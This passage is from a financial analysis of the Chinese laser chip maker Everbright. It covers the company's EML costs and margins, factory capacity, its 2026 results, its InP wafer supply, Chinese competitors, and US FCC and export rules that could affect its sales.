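| Materials per chip | 35 yuan | 23 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Labour, manufacturing and other costs per chip | 1.2 yuan | 0.8 yuan | 0.5 yuan |
| 800G modules equipped, at eight chips each | 110,000 | 170,000 | 270,000 |

The rough guess depends heavily on the VCSEL price, which may have changed in 2025, so the discount of a third is little more than an illustration. The module counts assume that every chip went into an 800G module. Still, Customer F was clearly buying for production. Even 0.9 million chips are enough for some 55,000 links, more than anyone needs for trials.

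By the same estimate, Everbright spent only 0.5 to 1.2 yuan per EML on labour, manufacturing and other costs of its own. In 2024 it spent 0.81 yuan on these per VCSEL, a chip that sold for only 4.47 yuan and has no modulator. An EML takes more steps to make, so if Everbright had carried out all of them, its costs per chip should have been well above those of a VCSEL. The figures are more consistent with Everbright testing and handling the EMLs than with it carrying out every step.

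### Why the margin was so low

Yuanjie, the Chinese rival that sells mainly CW lasers, had a gross margin of 72.2% in 2025. Everbright cited that figure in its reply alongside its own product line's 12.8%, but noted that the two are not strictly comparable. CW lasers are easier to make than EMLs, and Yuanjie already sold them on a large scale, whereas Everbright was in its first year of EML sales and had one customer. Yuanjie's higher margin therefore doesn't show how far Everbright lags behind in manufacturing or what Everbright could earn on EMLs.

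Everbright blames its low margin on the discount and the cost of semi-finished materials. By the estimates above, if it sold 1.4 million chips, each cost about 24 yuan, and charging the full import price of 39 yuan would have given it a margin of about 39%. If the discount was the largest possible, the margin at full price would have been about 60%. If the discount was only 10%, charging full price would have raised the margin to just 17%, and the cost of the semi-finished materials would be the main problem.

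To raise the low margin, Everbright is looking for new customers who will pay market-based prices, plans to sell communication products besides EMLs, and is adding capacity in stages, which it expects to lower costs through larger volumes and better yields. It gave no dates or target margins. Tianheng and Huatai United accepted that the causes of the low margin were temporary, but Everbright warned that its overall margin could fall if communication chips became a larger part of its sales without becoming more profitable. The margin of the combined product line fell from 14.4% in the first nine months of 2025 to 10.0% in the fourth quarter, though a change in the mix of VCSELs and EMLs could account for some of the drop.

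The share of materials in the cost of an EML is a better indicator than the margin of how much of the chip's production Everbright does itself, because the selling price does not affect it. New customers paying full price would raise the margin even if Everbright kept buying semi-finished materials. If Everbright takes over growing and processing the wafers, materials should fall from 97% of the cost of an EML towards 67%, their share of the cost of its VCSELs.

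## Producing more: capacity, materials, competitors and trade rules

In the first half of 2026, Everbright sold 166 million yuan of optical communication chips, more than four times as much as in the whole of 2025. Its overall gross margin fell to about 25%. It had not finished the production lines where it plans to make more of these chips itself.

### Capacity in 2025

The exchange asked for the capacity of each product line. Everbright answered with figures for its main equipment, which most of its products share, and gave no separate figure for EMLs. The last column multiplies capacity by use:

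| Step | Monthly capacity | Use in 2024 | Use in 2025 | Monthly volume in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy (MOCVD reactors) | 4,992 wafers | 46% | 59% | about 2,950 wafers |
| Lithography | 4,600 wafers | 47% | 61% | about 2,810 wafers |
| Gold metal | 3,000 wafers | 73% | 93% | 2,790 wafers |
| Chip inspection | 5 million chips | 37% | 67% | 3.35 million chips |

The three wafer steps handled almost the same number of wafers, which suggests that most wafers go through each step once. The gold step, which forms the electrical contacts, therefore limits the factory's output. It had room for only about 210 more wafers a month, so most of the idle reactor time could not have produced finished chips.

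Still, 210 wafers a month would have been more than enough for the EMLs Everbright sold in 2025. If it sold 1.4 million and each wafer holds 10,000 chips, 30% of which pass, it needed about 40 wafers a month, or about 120 if only 10% pass. An EML wafer goes back into the reactor for the grating and usually again for the modulator, but the reactors had spare capacity for another 2,000 wafers a month.

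A general lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why Everbright bought semi-finished materials in 2025. The company gave two reasons, competition for shared equipment and the time needed to build or convert lines, and the second fits the figures better. Makers often keep separate reactors for GaAs and InP because residue from one material can contaminate the other, so a factory can have idle reactors and still lack the capacity to grow InP. It could also lack people who can make the joint between laser and modulator, a shortage that wouldn't appear in a capacity table.

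Everbright's main equipment purchases in 2025 were 21 machines costing 24.5 million yuan in total, including a lithography machine for 6-inch wafers, an oxidation furnace, a coating system, and ageing and test equipment. The list contains no MOCVD reactor. The lithography machine and the furnace were probably not for EMLs, because InP laser wafers are usually smaller than 6 inches and oxidation is normally a step in making VCSELs.

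By 2026 the capacity shortage was probably more widespread. If each chip sold for 26 yuan, which is a guess, sales of 166 million yuan in six months would equal 6.4 million chips, or about 350 wafers a month at a 30% yield. That is more than the gold step's spare capacity in 2025. The actual number depends on prices and product mix, which Everbright has not disclosed.

### New lines and minority stakes

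Everbright is expanding its capacity for optical communication chips in stages. The exchange asked when new capacity would reach full output, but Everbright gave it no output target or completion date for this project. It did promise another 8,000 industrial laser modules a month.

Everbright is also putting up a building for what it calls an advanced compound-semiconductor platform, where it will develop and produce lasers and electronic devices. The structure cost 156 million yuan and passed its completion inspection on 26 December 2025. In July 2026 contractors were still fitting out the workshops, and Everbright planned to buy and install the equipment afterwards. New reactors then need months of trial growth, and module makers will probably want to test chips from a new line before accepting them. Large shipments from the building are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

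Everbright's spending has picked up. Its construction in progress, the accounting item for unfinished buildings and equipment not yet in use, was 53 million yuan at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had reached 245 million, according to the financial site CFi (中财网) in *长光华芯光通信放量 扣非利润转正迎业绩拐点* (2026). The figure covers all of Everbright's businesses, so an unknown part of it is for industrial lasers.

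Two other projects belong to companies in which Everbright holds a minority stake. Xingyue Photonics (星钥光子) is building a line for silicon photonics chips. At a results briefing on 30 September 2026, Everbright's chairman, Min Dayong, said the line should be able to run the full process by the end of 2026 and start production in 2027, according to *长光华芯：光芯片长期来看不排除有价格下降的可能* (Securities Times, 证券时报, 2026).

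Everbright's filing lists Xingyue as an associate, a company it influences but doesn't control. Brokers' notes tend to count Xingyue's 8-inch line as Everbright's own, and one that CFi summarised in November 2026 calls Xingyue a subsidiary. That note puts the first phase of the line at 1.2 billion yuan. Everbright put in 45 million yuan in 2025, less than 4% of that amount, and its share of Xingyue's loss implies a stake of about 31%. The stake may have changed since, because the value of Everbright's holdings in associates rose by another 108 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026. Everbright will record its share of Xingyue's profit or loss but won't count Xingyue's sales as revenue. It also hopes to sell CW lasers to go with the silicon chips.

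The other company, Xingyuan (星沅光电), is much smaller but closer to Everbright's work, since it aims to develop high-end InP laser chips. Everbright invested 1.25 million yuan, and its share of Xingyuan's 2025 loss implies a 20% stake. Everbright has not explained how the two companies will divide the work. If it later bought finished or partly finished lasers from Xingyuan, materials would still make up most of Everbright's costs, and most of the profit from making the chips would go to Xingyuan's other owners.

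### Results in 2026

Optical communication chips now drive Everbright's growth, which was not true in 2025. The half-year report shows 166 million yuan in revenue from these chips, 43% of Everbright's total, compared with 195 million from high-power single emitters and only 2.9 million from VCSELs (Huang (黄), 2026, *营收增长83%、扣非仍亏损，长光华芯归母净利增长238%主要靠光子基金公允价值变动*).

First-half revenue rose by about 177 million yuan from a year earlier. VCSELs and communication chips together brought in only 26.7 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, so communication chips must account for at least 139 million yuan of the increase, or nearly four fifths.

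Net profit grew even faster than revenue, by 149% over nine months, but little of it came from Everbright's ordinary business. The third-quarter figures below come mainly from Guo (郭, 2026), in *受益于光通信业务快速增长 长光华芯前三季度归母净利增148.66% 哈勃投资退出前十大股东*, and the third-quarter gross margin from CFi's *长光华芯Q3营收增92.86% 光通信放量驱动第二成长曲线* (2026):

| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 391 | 242 | 633 |
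| Growth from a year earlier | 83% | 93% | 86% |
| Net profit (million yuan) | 30.3 | 21.7 | 52.1 |
| Profit excluding one-off items (million yuan) | −10.4 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| Gross margin | 25.1% | 24.5% | about 25% |

Most of Everbright's net profit in the first half came from a 24.7 million yuan rise in the value of a photonics investment fund it helps run. Excluding such items, the company earned 2.8 million yuan in nine months, or 0.4% of revenue, compared with a loss of 32.9 million yuan in 2025.

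The gross margin has dropped about eleven points from 36% in the first nine months of 2025, as Everbright had warned it might. Everbright has not disclosed its 2026 margin on communication chips, but it can be estimated from the totals. If its other products earned about 37% in the first half of 2026, as they did in 2025, they contributed some 83 million of the 98 million yuan of gross profit. That leaves 15 million for communication chips, a margin of about 9%, the same as in 2025. The estimate would be 18% if the other products earned 30%, and 5% if they earned 40%. Chips made in-house at a good yield and sold at full price should have earned a higher margin than any of these estimates.

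Fixed costs took up a smaller share of revenue. Research spending was about 88 million yuan in the first nine months, hardly more than a year earlier, while revenue nearly doubled. This helps explain how Everbright returned to a small profit despite a thinner margin.

Everbright's operations used 157 million yuan of cash in the first half, which the company attributed to building up stock for its communication business. This is consistent with continued purchases of semi-finished materials, though stock also includes ordinary wafers and other supplies. Operations brought in 125 million yuan in the third quarter, according to CFi, so the earlier outflow was at least partly due to timing.

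Growth was uneven from quarter to quarter. Second-quarter revenue was 261 million yuan, twice that of the first quarter, according to CFi's *长光华芯光通信放量 AI算力驱动营收翻倍* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was 7% lower than in the second. One large customer's ordering pattern could cause such swings, and press accounts of the results name no new module makers. Without a customer breakdown, the possibility that the increase came from Customer F alone cannot be ruled out.

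Everbright has scheduled a briefing on its third-quarter results for 7 December 2026, according to its *关于召开2026年第三季度业绩说明会的公告* (2026). The notice lists a new finance director, Chen Xiaodong (陈晓东). The post was vacant from October 2025 until May 2026. The most useful figure Everbright could give at the briefing would be the share of materials in the cost of an EML.

### Wafers and reactors

Min said in September that Everbright's supply of InP wafers was secure, and that the company buys from several suppliers in China and abroad and monitors its stocks. In the wider market, InP wafers are still in short supply, along with high-end EMLs and high-power CW lasers, according to a broker's note summarised in CFi's *AI光芯片巨头集体扩产 通信产业链量价齐升周期开启* (2026).

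Both can be true, because Everbright is a small buyer. Its yield matters as much as its contracts, since doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers it needs. Min's assurance covers only the wafers Everbright buys itself. If another company grows the layers for Everbright's EMLs, that company needs wafers too.

Most of the world's InP wafers come from Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals of Japan and from AXT, an American company with factories in China. Sumitomo also sells lasers, so it is both a possible supplier to Everbright and a competitor. In its reply, Everbright names one Chinese source, Yunnan Xinyao (云南鑫耀), but only for mechanical-grade InP wafers used in research. That grade is normally used to set up and test equipment, so the purchase doesn't show that Everbright makes its commercial chips on Chinese wafers. Another Chinese producer, 鼎泰芯源 of Zhuhai, says in its *2025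 年 1 月 1 日至 2026 年 3 月 31 日财务报表附注* (2026) that its business is making InP and gallium antimonide wafers.

In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for InP and for trimethylindium and triethylindium, two compounds that supply the indium in an MOCVD reactor. The controls do not restrict what Everbright buys from Chinese suppliers, and they may even help it if wafers that would have gone to foreign laser makers stay in China. A Japanese restriction on wafer exports to China would be a danger to Everbright, at least until Chinese wafers are good enough for EMLs. Finished lasers are not on the Chinese list, so a module maker doesn't need one of these licences to export a module with an InP chip inside.

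MOCVD reactors are a separate constraint. Aixtron of Germany is the leading supplier of these machines for InP, and a laser maker that needs them quickly has few alternatives. Everbright has not announced reactor orders or delivery dates for its communication lines. These would be a better guide to its output in 2027 than the completion of a building.

### Chinese rivals and the shift to CW lasers

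Everbright is expanding, but some Chinese competitors have bigger plans. Yuanjie intends to spend 4.27 billion yuan on a laser-chip park, according to CFi. That is nearly five times the value of Everbright's fixed assets at the end of 2025. Shijia Photonics (仕佳光子), of Henan province, plans to raise up to 2.8 billion yuan by selling shares, mainly for CW lasers and for chips that combine and separate wavelengths.

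Another rival, Source Photonics (索尔思光电), makes both EMLs and optical modules, so it can use its own chips and has less reason to buy Everbright's. San'an Optoelectronics (三安光电), a rival best known for LED chips, has long experience running MOCVD reactors on a large scale and also makes InP chips. As with Everbright, that experience alone is not enough to make a good EML.

Yuanjie and Shijia are both investing in CW lasers, and according to the broker's note in CFi, module makers will move from EMLs towards silicon photonics. That shift would be a problem for Everbright, because almost all its communication sales in 2025 were EMLs. By CIC's figures, Yuanjie sold about 375 million yuan of CW lasers for silicon photonics in 2025, ten times Everbright's revenue from all its communication chips. Because silicon photonics modules need fewer lasers, the number of laser chips sold would also grow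 more slowly than the number of modules.

Everbright's new equipment would still be useful after the shift. Apart from the modulator, a CW laser needs much the same steps as an EML, and the same reactors can often make either. Skill in joining a laser to a modulator would lose value, but Everbright may not yet have fully mastered it. Strong light output and well-protected edges would matter more, and Everbright's industrial experience should help with both. It could therefore do better in high-power CW lasers than in EMLs. But Min described the Xingyue investment as preparation for future CW sales, which suggests that those sales were still small.

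Prices are another reason for caution. In July 2026, Everbright told the exchange that the shortage of fast laser chips, and the price rises that came with it, would probably last until 2028, and that its new capacity carried no risk of a glut. But in September, Min said that prices were fairly stable because supply was tight, and that they could fall in the long run as yields improved, factories expanded and new companies entered the market.

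A fall in prices would hurt Everbright more than Yuanjie. On the 2025 figures, an 8% cut in the price of the 100G EML would wipe out the gross profit unless costs fell too. Yuanjie, with a gross margin of 72%, could absorb a much larger cut. And if Everbright's new lines reach full output only in 2028, it may have paid for them during the shortage but have to sell their chips after the shortage ends.

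### Overseas customers and American rules

Nearly all of Everbright's direct customers are in China. It sold only 8.3 million yuan abroad in the first half of 2026, or 2% of revenue. Its communication chips reach foreign customers mainly through Chinese module makers. Innolight, one of the largest, earned 39.6 billion of its 41.8 billion yuan of revenue overseas in the same period, according to The Standard's *Zhongji Innolights H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times* (2026). Everbright has not named Innolight as a customer, but any large Chinese module maker is likely to depend on American cloud companies.

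Everbright has also begun to approach the final buyers directly. It said in September that it had made contact with all the mainstream buyers and was showing them its technology. This is still far from approval, but a cloud company that already knows Everbright may be more willing to try a module that contains its chips.

An American restriction could therefore reduce Everbright's sales even though the company sells almost nothing to the United States. TMTPost's October 2026 commentary describes Chinese laser chips as "in the shadow of the FCC", the US Federal Communications Commission, but confuses the FCC's powers with the foreign direct product rule. The FCC decides which electronic equipment may be sold in the United States, so it could close that market to modules containing Everbright's chips. The Commerce Department's foreign direct product rule can stop companies outside America from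 supplying certain buyers with goods made using American technology, which could make it harder for Everbright to buy equipment if it became a target.

The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a security risk and refuses to approve new models of that equipment. In October 2025 it voted to also refuse approval to devices that contain certain modular components from companies on the list, such as Huawei. A bare laser chip does not normally need its own FCC approval, so these rules would affect it only through the module or switch that contains it. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, regardless of manufacturer. A similar rule for optical modules could cover Everbright's chips if it defined lasers as critical components. If it covered only modules made in China or by named companies, Everbright's chips could still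 be acceptable in other modules.

Hubble, Huawei's investment arm, cut its stake in Everbright to 1.35% in the first half of 2026 and was no longer among its ten largest shareholders by the end of September. Under the FCC's 2022 rules, ownership makes a company an affiliate only above 10%, so even Hubble's earlier 3.4% stake would not have made Everbright an affiliate of Huawei.

Everbright's industrial business could also attract attention because its high-power bars go mainly into scientific research, medicine and what the company calls "national strategic high technology", a phrase that often includes defence in Chinese filings. The US Commerce Department has restricted other Chinese companies over military ties. Even without a formal restriction, an American cloud company might prefer a laser supplier with no suspected military ties.
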